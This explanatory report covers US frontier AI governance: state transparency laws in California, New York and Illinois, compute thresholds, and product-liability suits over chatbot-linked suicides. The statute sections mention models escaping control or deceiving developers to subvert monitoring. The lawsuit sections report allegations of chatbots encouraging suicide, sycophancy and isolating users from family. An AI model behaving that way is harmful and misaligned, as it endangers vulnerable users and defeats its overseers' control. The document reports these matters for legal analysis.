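# Frontier AI in the United States: Governance by Courts and Companies Without a Federal License

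## What must a company do before it trains or releases a frontier model in the United States?

No law in the United States requires a company to hold a government license before it trains or releases a frontier model. Lawsuits, the companies' own safety rules, the laws of a few states and a nonbinding accord with the White House govern these models instead. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, can afford to build one. Training uses many thousands of chips for weeks or months to adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts its training data well.

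A license is permission that a company must have before it may lawfully begin an activity. For example, a manufacturer may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, and the agency can refuse. Registration and reporting also require a company to send forms to an agency, but the company does not need the agency's approval to proceed. Disclosure is a duty to publish information. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, which a court imposes after the harm has occurred.

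Of licensing, registration, disclosure and liability, only licensing lets an official stop a model before it harms anyone. Registration and disclosure duties also mostly apply before any harm, though a duty to report an accident begins only when one happens. Liability applies after harm, so it prevents harm only to the extent that companies take care in advance because they expect to pay. The state can, by contrast, fine a company for failing to file a required report even if nobody was hurt.

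### Counting the computation

To decide which models a rule covers, lawmakers want a test that a company can apply before training, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. They have mostly used the size of the training run, measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations: single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication or one addition. The usual estimate is

C = 6ND

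where C is the training computation in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) in the training data. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards costs about twice that, so four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and for these N is the number of active parameters rather than the total.

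Training a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is a fifth over the 10^26 threshold in several past and present US rules. The run crosses that threshold after about 16.7 trillion tokens. A company that stopped at 16 trillion would have used 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP and might think it was under the threshold, but the state laws discussed below also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training that rewards the model for good outputs). A little more than 4 × 10^24 FLOP of that would put the model over. The formula also tends to underestimate the computation used in reinforcement learning, because the model must first generate the text it then learns from, which takes computation too.

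Computation is a fairly poor proxy for danger, since a better-designed run can reach the same ability with fewer operations. The state laws also don't expressly require a company to submit its count to anyone. California's legislature seems to have anticipated such problems. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model and consider whether outsiders could verify who falls under it.

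### The federal reporting duty of 2023

The 10^26 line entered US policy through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training, or planning to train, a model above the line. The line was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A company had to report its training plans, its measures against theft of the weights, and the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president certain powers over industry, for its legal authority.

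That order would have required the company to report the example run, but it gave Commerce no power to approve or refuse a model, so the company would not have had to wait. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule for quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Congress has not replaced the order with a statute, although members have introduced bills that would. A company that starts the example run in December 2026 therefore does not have to file a comparable report with the federal government.

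### Three state laws

California acted first. After vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom convened a working group to draft a policy framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). On September 29, 2025, he signed SB 1047's successor, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, commonly called SB 53. In its briefing *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), the law firm DLA Piper expected the act to be the country's broadest public transparency law for AI developers. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) archives the full text.

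Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, a week after President Trump signed an order against state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). She signed it on the understanding that legislators would change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill put broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity." To fix this, the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the whole original article with one that follows long stretches of California's SB 53 word for word. Hochul signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so descriptions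 of the act from 2025 are wrong about several of its current terms.

Illinois followed in early July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies one major new requirement, a yearly audit by an independent third party. Few companies would withhold a flagship model from all three states, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard. That seems right for now, though a federal law could displace them.

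All three states draw the same two lines. A "frontier developer" is one that trains, or has begun to train, a model above 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. The laws differ on these points:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
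|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Filing needed to develop or deploy | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years | Disclosure statement, renewed at least yearly |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
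| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |

The Illinois penalties are the ones Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives for the act as signed.

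### Starting the run

If the company behind the example run sells its models nationwide and had more than $500 million in revenue last year, it is a large frontier developer in every one of these states. Because the test is based on revenue, a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sold very little is not "large" and avoids the heavier duties, unless it has a high-revenue affiliate. In California and New York, the definition includes a developer that "intends to use" enough computing power to pass the 10^26 threshold, so the company qualifies from the first day of training. The definition also refers to the computing power that the developer itself uses, so a small firm that downloads and lightly tunes someone else's open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run) seems to fall outside it.

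In December 2026, a company can begin training without filing a form with anyone. California does require a safety framework (the act calls it a "frontier AI framework"), which is a public document on how the company handles catastrophic risk. The act defines that risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user.

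The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company would regard a model's capabilities as dangerous, the safeguards it would then apply, its use of outside testers, and the security of unreleased weights. SB 53 lets the company decide what to write about each subject but requires it to follow what it writes. This requirement is the part of the act with the most force, because the attorney general can sue a company for breaking what would otherwise be a voluntary promise. The company can change its framework without anyone's consent, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of making a material change.

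From January 1, 2027, New York adds the requirement closest to a license in any of these laws. Section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. This is registration rather than licensing, because the statement covers only the company's names and addresses, its main owners (for a private company, anyone with 5 percent or more), and three people whom officials can contact. It need not include test results or any argument that the model is safe. The office can insist on a complete form, but the section gives it no ground for rejecting one, and there is no waiting period after filing. Illinois has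 a nearly identical requirement from the same date.

The portal for these filings opened on November 10, 2026. The specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a whole year, plus the unpaid assessment. The $1 million fines in the headline of Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) come from a different section, which covers failures such as not publishing a required document, violating one's own framework or not reporting an incident. An attorney general might argue that failing to file a statement falls under that section too, since section 1428 allows its penalty on top of any other. No court has had to decide this question.

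The location of the work determines whether the example run needs the New York filing while it is still training. The act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. If the chips and researchers are all in Texas, the company probably doesn't have to file until New Yorkers get access. If any part of the development happens in New York, the company must have filed by January 1.

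### Using the model inside the company

Companies use new models internally, often to write code and do further AI research, before releasing them to customers. None of the three laws requires a company to wait before using a model this way. But SB 53 requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule of the company's choosing. In New York, any schedule other than quarterly needs the office's agreement. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests in both states.

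This clause requires the company to pass on a summary of "any" assessment it makes, but does not itself require it to make one. The pressure to do so comes from the framework, which must describe how the company assesses and manages the risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. A company with a vague framework could perhaps send very little. Giving the model to an outside laboratory for testing does not count as deploying it either, because all three statutes exclude access given mainly for development or evaluation from their definitions of "deploy."

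### Releasing it

When a company releases a frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. Every frontier developer must include the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. A system card, the technical document companies already usually publish with a new model, meets the requirement if it contains all this information.

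The report is due "before, or concurrently with," deployment, so the company may publish it and release the model at the same time. No agency has to read the report first, and no statute sets a level of danger at which a model can't be released. If the company's own framework rules out release until certain safeguards are working, releasing the model without them is a violation. The statutes also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

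John Bailey makes a serious case for this approach in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. He argues that lawmakers should begin by requiring disclosure because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. A legislature that had written fixed test scores into law in 2025 would probably regret them by now. But his argument does not show that disclosure alone will restrain a company that has openly decided to accept a risk.

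Illinois will go somewhat further by requiring annual outside audits of large developers from January 1, 2028. The auditor must have no financial interest in the company, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the auditor check whether the company has complied with the section on frameworks and transparency. The auditor does not have to judge whether the model is safe, and release does not depend on the audit's findings.

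### Reporting an incident

The company must report any "critical safety incident," whether it happens during training, during internal use or after release. The three laws cover the same four kinds of incident. The first is theft or alteration of the model's weights, or unauthorized access to them, that results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes. The third is a loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

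These definitions cover less than the phrase suggests. If a thief copies the weights of the example model and nobody is injured, the company does not, on a plain reading, have to report the theft. It is less clear whether the company must report a model that escapes its test environment and breaks into a stranger's server. If nobody is injured and the damage is modest, the incident would have to qualify under the deception clause, where the meaning of "materially increased" is open to dispute.

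California gives a company 15 days from discovery to report a qualifying incident. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, and that period can begin once the company knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so it cannot delay the deadline by investigating slowly. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the company to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A company that operates nationally will presumably follow the 72-hour deadline everywhere from January.

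### What happens to a company that does not comply

Only each state's attorney general can sue for the larger penalties. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a far smaller share. But the fines apply per violation, and the statutes do not define how to count violations, so a long-running breach could cost more than the maximum for a single violation. SB 53 also requires smaller frontier developers to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but its penalty clause names only large developers, as does New York's main penalty clause.

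New York has been hiring staff to enforce its act. The new office in the Department of Financial Services made its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office can also write rules and may consider new reporting and publication requirements without new legislation, a power that California did not give its Office of Emergency Services. Spangler reported that Hochul has said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch." The act's rulemaking section currently covers carrying out the act and adding to what companies report or publish, so requiring a kill switch would probably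 take another statute.

The RAISE Act gives private people no right to sue over violations, so someone injured by a model has to rely on their rights under other law, which the act leaves unchanged.

If the example model comes out in the spring of 2027, its developer will have to publish a framework and a transparency report. It will also have to give state officials two registration forms, periodic summaries of any internal risk assessments, and prompt notice of any critical incident. No federal statute requires the developer to ask permission to train or release the model.

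## When a chatbot harms its user, who can sue and what must they prove?

Because the state frontier AI laws leave enforcement to officials, a person harmed by a chatbot must sue under older, more general state law, mostly the product liability rules that also cover cars, drugs and power tools. A user who survives can sue in their own name. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a San Francisco case in which a disabled man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide. If the user has died, the family can bring a wrongful death claim for its own loss and a survival action, which is the claim the dead person could have brought.

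Almost all the claims in these cases are still unproven. No jury appears to have decided whether a chatbot caused its user's death, and the main rulings so far concern whether a case may go ahead.

The best-known case is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to the family's lawyers at Edelson PC (2026), his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, allege that GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made him dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him specific instructions. Their *Complaint* (2025) contains seven causes of action. Four are for defective design and failure to warn, each brought under both strict liability and negligence. The others are violation of California's Unfair Competition Law, wrongful death and survival.

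Seven more suits followed in California on November 6, 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager. Fortune (2025) reported that they also allege assisted suicide and involuntary manslaughter. A civil court cannot convict anyone of manslaughter, so the plaintiffs are presumably citing criminal law as a standard for how the company should have behaved. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a law firm's guide to the legal theories plaintiffs are trying, examines one of the seven suits, over the death of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin.

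California has since added a narrower basis for suing with SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. People injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law does not help the families of people who died in 2025, and lawyers will probably argue about whether a general assistant like ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot.

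### The steps of a product liability claim

Product liability makes a seller liable for harm caused by a product that is defectively designed, defectively made or sold without adequate warning. Under strict product liability, the plaintiff doesn't have to show that the seller was careless, but must first show that the chatbot is a product.

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), an influential summary of American case law, defines a product as tangible personal property sold for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, also count if they are distributed and used in a similar enough way. A chatbot isn't tangible, but a company designs it once and supplies it to millions of strangers, and courts created strict liability largely because products were supplied this way. The parents of a 19-year-old who died of a drug overdose have asked a California court to treat ChatGPT as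 a product, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose*.

California's Supreme Court set out two tests for a defective design in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), and a plaintiff can win under either. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and drawbacks would have been. This is unusually favorable to plaintiffs, who in many other states must prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

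In a November 2025 memorandum, the plaintiffs' lawyers described the alleged defects in ChatGPT. The memorandum supported a request to coordinate their cases, which the Superior Court of California later granted in its *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). The lawyers object to ChatGPT's humanlike mannerisms, its sycophancy (a tendency to agree with users and affirm their emotions), and its memory, which stores intimate personal details. They also say that OpenAI built ChatGPT to prolong conversations and that its constant availability lets it displace human relationships.

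The Raines cite OpenAI's own software as evidence of a safer alternative. They allege that the company could already detect and block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to stop conversations about self-harm in the same way, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. In the overdose case, eWeek reported, the parents allege that earlier versions of ChatGPT sometimes refused questions about drug use that GPT-4o answered. If true, that would be strong evidence that a safer design was feasible, because OpenAI had already released one.

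But an automatic cutoff has costs too. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that comes to

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week.

A hard stop would have ended the conversations of more than a million people a week, some of whom may have had nobody else to talk to at that moment. The plaintiffs can use the same number to show that the company knew the danger was common. A jury would probably hear a lot about intermediate designs, such as a model that keeps talking but refuses to discuss methods, or an alert to a parent.

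To win a failure-to-warn claim in California, the plaintiff must show that the company knew of the risk, or could have known of it from the scientific knowledge available at the time, and did not give an adequate warning. The plaintiff must also show that a warning would have made a difference. If the user was a teenager, that probably means showing what a parent would have done with the warning. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, published in August 2024, discussed the possibility that users would become emotionally reliant on the model. This helps the plaintiffs show that OpenAI knew of the risk, though the card was written for specialists and few parents are likely to have read it.

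Causation may well be the hardest part. The plaintiff has to prove that the defect was a substantial factor in the harm, and the death of a user doesn't prove that by itself. The plaintiffs' memorandum gives a figure of 67.7 million weekly ChatGPT users in the United States as of August 2025. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT had no effect at all and its users died at the national rate, one would still expect

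67,700,000 × 14 / 100,000 ≈ 9,500

suicides among them every year. Many of these people would have discussed their troubles with the chatbot first.

Each family has to show what happened in its own case. The main evidence is the record of the conversations, which is far more detailed than anything a plaintiff would have in a suit over, say, a violent film. In the case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, the family's lawyers also rely on a police investigation that they say found no family or emotional cause for his death, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). His father told a reporter that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. Lawyers can search a transcript that closely, but the count doesn't show that the conversations caused the death, and OpenAI will presumably look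 for other causes in the same record.

The last step is damages. A wrongful death claim covers the family's losses, including financial support and companionship. In California, punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, generally come through the survival action instead. This is one reason families plead both claims. To win punitive damages, the plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than for the rest of the case.

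Plaintiffs can also sue for negligence. They must prove that the company was careless, but not that the chatbot is a product, so a company that convinces the court its chatbot is not a product still has to defend the rest of the case.

### "It is not a product"

Developers argue that a chatbot provides a service, or expresses ideas, and that strict liability covers neither. Their best-known precedent is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to pick and eat wild ones. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the book's contents were ideas and not a product, so the publisher was not strictly liable. A company can argue that errors in a chatbot's answers are not product defects for the same reason.

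Plaintiffs reply that they are suing over how the company built the software. The *Winter* court itself suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be a product. But a chatbot's design harms people mostly through its output. A missing age check is plainly part of the app's design. Sycophancy is harder to classify because it is both a tendency the developer trained into the model and a quality of the text the model produces.

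Google argued more specifically in *Gavalas v. Google*, a federal case in California, that a chatbot's dynamic outputs are not a suitable target for product liability, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Google made this argument in a motion to dismiss filed on May 15, 2026, asking the court to end the case early because the facts alleged, even if true, give no legal claim. Joel Gavalas alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot drew his 36-year-old son, Jonathan, into a delusional world before Jonathan's suicide in October 2025. Edelson PC, which represents the father, calls the case the first wrongful death suit over Gemini.

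The argument has some force, because a chatbot's "defective condition" is hard to identify. A jury can examine a ladder in the condition in which it left the factory, but a chatbot composes a new reply each time, partly in response to what the user has typed, and two people who ask the same question can get different answers.

But the outputs vary around tendencies that the developer can measure and change. Suppose one version of a model gives dangerous encouragement in 1 of 100 simulated crisis conversations, and another version in 1 of 10,000. The developer can't predict which conversations will go wrong, just as an airbag maker can't predict which airbags will fail, but it would be odd to call the two versions equally safe. The unpredictability argument works better against a plaintiff who relies on a single bad reply than against one who can show a pattern across many users, so the amount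 of test data plaintiffs obtain from the companies may matter a good deal. There seems to be no reported ruling on Google's motion.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields websites from most liability for what other people post on them. It bars treating the provider of an interactive computer service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider." An information content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

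A developer could argue that a chatbot's output comes from other people, because the user supplies the prompt and the model learned its phrasing and facts from text written by others. On this view, the model resembles a search engine that displays short extracts from web pages.

That comparison looks weak for most of what the families complain about. A search engine copies sentences that somebody else wrote, while a chatbot mostly generates new ones. The words "in part" also make it hard for a developer to show that it played no role in creating them. During the argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside the protection, but the Supreme Court didn't decide the question. The defense would be more plausible if a chatbot had reproduced a passage from a website that gives dangerous advice.

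Plaintiffs can also argue that the product's design was dangerous, which does not depend on who wrote the words. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons had died in a high-speed crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. The appeals court let the case proceed because the parents were suing Snap as the designer of a dangerous feature, not as a publisher. Claims about a chatbot's memory, age checks and parental controls fit that reasoning fairly well.

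### The First Amendment

Civil damages can violate the First Amendment, because a large award can suppress speech as effectively as a ban. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court dismissed a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who shot himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music. The court held that the songs were protected speech and did not incite him to immediate action. Developers say the same principle protects a chatbot's words, and that users have a right to receive them whether or not a machine can have rights.

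Plaintiffs answer that the First Amendment protects human expression, and that no person chose or approved the words that reached the user. They also point out that Osbourne's record was the same for every listener, while a chatbot replies to one person, who may already have disclosed a plan to die. In 2019, Massachusetts's highest court rejected Michelle Carter's free-speech defense and upheld her manslaughter conviction for urging her boyfriend to go through with his suicide. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down a ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld the ban on assisting one. If courts in the chatbot cases follow Minnesota, a plaintiff whose transcript contains instructions would have a much stronger case than one whose transcript contains only sympathy for the idea of suicide.

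Relying on both Section 230 and the First Amendment is awkward for a company. To claim Section 230 protection, it has to say that the words came from somebody else, but its First Amendment defense is strongest if the words express its own choices. The two positions aren't strictly contradictory, since a bookshop has First Amendment rights in selling books it did not write, but a judge is likely to ask which position the company is taking.

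### Suicide and misuse

Courts traditionally treated suicide as an intervening cause, a deliberate act that broke the causal link between the defendant's wrong and the death, but they have developed exceptions. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court said that a defendant who intentionally caused serious mental distress could be liable for a resulting suicide. For a negligent defendant to be liable, the court required that the person have had a mental condition that left them unable to control the suicidal impulse.

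OpenAI can also cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). A 24-year-old man had died by suicide after counseling from his pastors, and California's Supreme Court held that they had no legal duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. A company that never claimed to be a therapist could argue that it has no such duty either.

The families reply that a safer design would have guarded against suicide, and that a suicide doesn't break the chain of causation when the danger of suicide is what made the design unsafe. They also say that the chatbot did more than fail to help. The pastors in *Nally* were sued mainly for what they did not do, while the Raines allege that the chatbot actively encouraged suicide and gave instructions. If they can prove that, *Nally* would help OpenAI much less.

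OpenAI has also raised the user's own conduct. In a November 2025 filing, it denied that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use, which required a parent's permission for users under 18 and prohibited using the service for self-harm. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and said Adam had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act," according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

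Misuse generally defeats a California product claim only if the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. That would be hard to argue for a company that knows over a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning. The warnings are a better defense, because a jury could conclude that the model repeatedly referred Adam to people who could help. His parents' case depends on persuading the jury that other replies undid whatever good the warnings did.

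### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

A federal trial court in Orlando, Florida, was the first to consider several of these defenses in a chatbot death case. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to invented characters on the app Character.AI, including one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024. She alleged that the app had drawn her son into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship, and that the Daenerys character urged him to "come home" to it in their last exchange. She sued Google because the founders had developed the underlying technology there and Google had later licensed it from their company.

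On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, such as the failure to confirm users' ages, and not from ideas or expression within it. She let the company assert its users' First Amendment right to receive speech but was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also allowed claims that Google had supplied a component and aided the wrongdoing. She dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

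Conway did not decide whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death, because a judge at that stage assumes that the alleged facts are true. She also did not rule that chatbot output is never speech, and a fuller record could have led her to conclude that it was speech. Character Technologies had not based its motion on Section 230, so the decision does not show whether that defense would succeed. Her distinction between the app and the ideas in it also does not settle the hardest cases, where the complaint is about how the model talks.

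*Garcia* will not resolve the question, because in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families who had brought similar cases in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. They did not disclose the terms. A trial had been due in November 2026. Because the case ended before any appeal, the ruling binds no other court, but lawyers on both sides still cite it, and a judge who wants to let a case proceed can follow its reasoning. The settlement isn't evidence of fault, since companies settle weak claims as well as strong ones, and both companies had reason to avoid a public trial over the death of a child.

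### The coordinated California cases

The suits against OpenAI are now the most likely to provide an answer. Plaintiffs had filed them in several counties, so lawyers for seven of the families and users asked a court to bring them together with *Raine*. OpenAI supported the request. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which is suing on behalf of the estate of a woman killed by her son. Edelson PC represents both opponents. The Raines presumably did not want their case, the oldest, to wait for newer ones.

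Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted the request after a hearing on January 30, 2026. His written order of February 3 lists 12 cases under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13, probably because the lawyers' list included one more case, which Murphy left out for lack of proper notice.

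Unlike a class action, coordination leaves each plaintiff with a separate claim, with separate evidence and damages, while a single judge manages the shared legal questions and the exchange of documents. Murphy decided only whether to coordinate the cases. He stayed them until a coordination trial judge was assigned, and the stay halted OpenAI's attempts to have claims dismissed by demurrer, the California equivalent of a motion to dismiss.

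The proceeding has grown quickly. Lanier Law Firm, one of the plaintiffs' firms, counted 19 cases in a notice (*Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*). On July 24, plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge that about two dozen suits could become 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Lawyers filed four more in San Francisco on October 14 and expect them to join the proceeding. The subject matter has broadened too. In a separate suit in California state court, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule on which she reduced her anti-seizure medication before she died (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

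As of early December 2026, more than 15 months after the Raines sued, the court appears not to have ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product, on Section 230 or on the First Amendment. It also appears not to have set a trial date. Swift reported that the litigation could last for years.

Social media litigation in the same state suggests where this could lead. In November 2025, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court ruled that juries would decide whether Meta, ByteDance, Alphabet and Snap had designed their platforms to addict young people, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social media giants must stand trial* (2025). In one of the trials that followed, *KGM v. Meta*, the jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube, including punitive damages, according to Lanier Law Firm, whose lawyer Rachel Lanier helped lead the plaintiff's team and now has the same role in the ChatGPT cases.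 The sum is tiny for companies of that size, but coordinated litigation can produce many verdicts. Fifty like this one would come to $300 million, and lawyers on both sides would use the early ones to price a settlement of the rest.

The San Francisco proceeding does not cover *Gavalas*, which is in federal court, or seven other federal cases in which families sue OpenAI over a school shooting by a ChatGPT user. Those seven raise the different question of what a company owes people harmed by its users. State and federal trial judges don't bind one another, so a state judge and a federal judge in San Francisco could for a time disagree on whether ChatGPT is a product.

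### What a state can seek that a family cannot

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June over similar concerns. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states share outside lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. As evidence, they cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings the company claimed for its app and its unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa has a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents.

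A state that sues OpenAI for deception has to prove that the company made misleading claims to consumers, not that ChatGPT killed anyone, so it avoids the causation problem that the families face. It also avoids the argument over whether a chatbot is a product, because consumer protection law covers services too. Section 230 is little help to OpenAI because the statements at issue are its own, and the First Amendment does not protect false advertising. OpenAI's better defense is probably that phrases such as "trustworthy and reliable" are ordinary sales talk that no reasonable customer would take as a factual promise, though that defense is harder to make for a specific age rating.

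States can also collect civil penalties, which are fines paid to the government, for each violation. Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act allows up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and Iowa's consumer fraud statute up to $40,000. Families can't collect such penalties under those laws. The total depends on what a court counts as one violation. If a Florida judge counted each of 50,000 teenage accounts, the maximum would be

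50,000 × $10,000 = $500 million,

but if the judge counted each misleading advertisement, it might be a few hundred thousand dollars.

An attorney general can usually demand documents before filing a suit, and an arbitration clause in the terms of use does not bind a state that never agreed to it. The state can also ask for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, that covers every user in the state. Families can ask for changes to the product too. The Raines want age verification and an automatic end to conversations about self-harm. But a private plaintiff can drop that request in exchange for money in a confidential settlement, as the families suing Character Technologies may have done, whereas an attorney general, as an elected or appointed official, will probably want to announce visible changes. A state can't recover a family's own damages for wrongful death.

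Nine state courts will now consider many of the same claims separately, so OpenAI could win in some and lose in others. It can't easily move the cases to a single federal court, because they rest mostly on state law and a state is not a citizen of any state for purposes of federal diversity jurisdiction. The companies may also face legal theories unrelated to safety claims. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies for practicing medicine without a license, alleging that its chatbots presented themselves as licensed practitioners and supplied license numbers, as Law360 reported.

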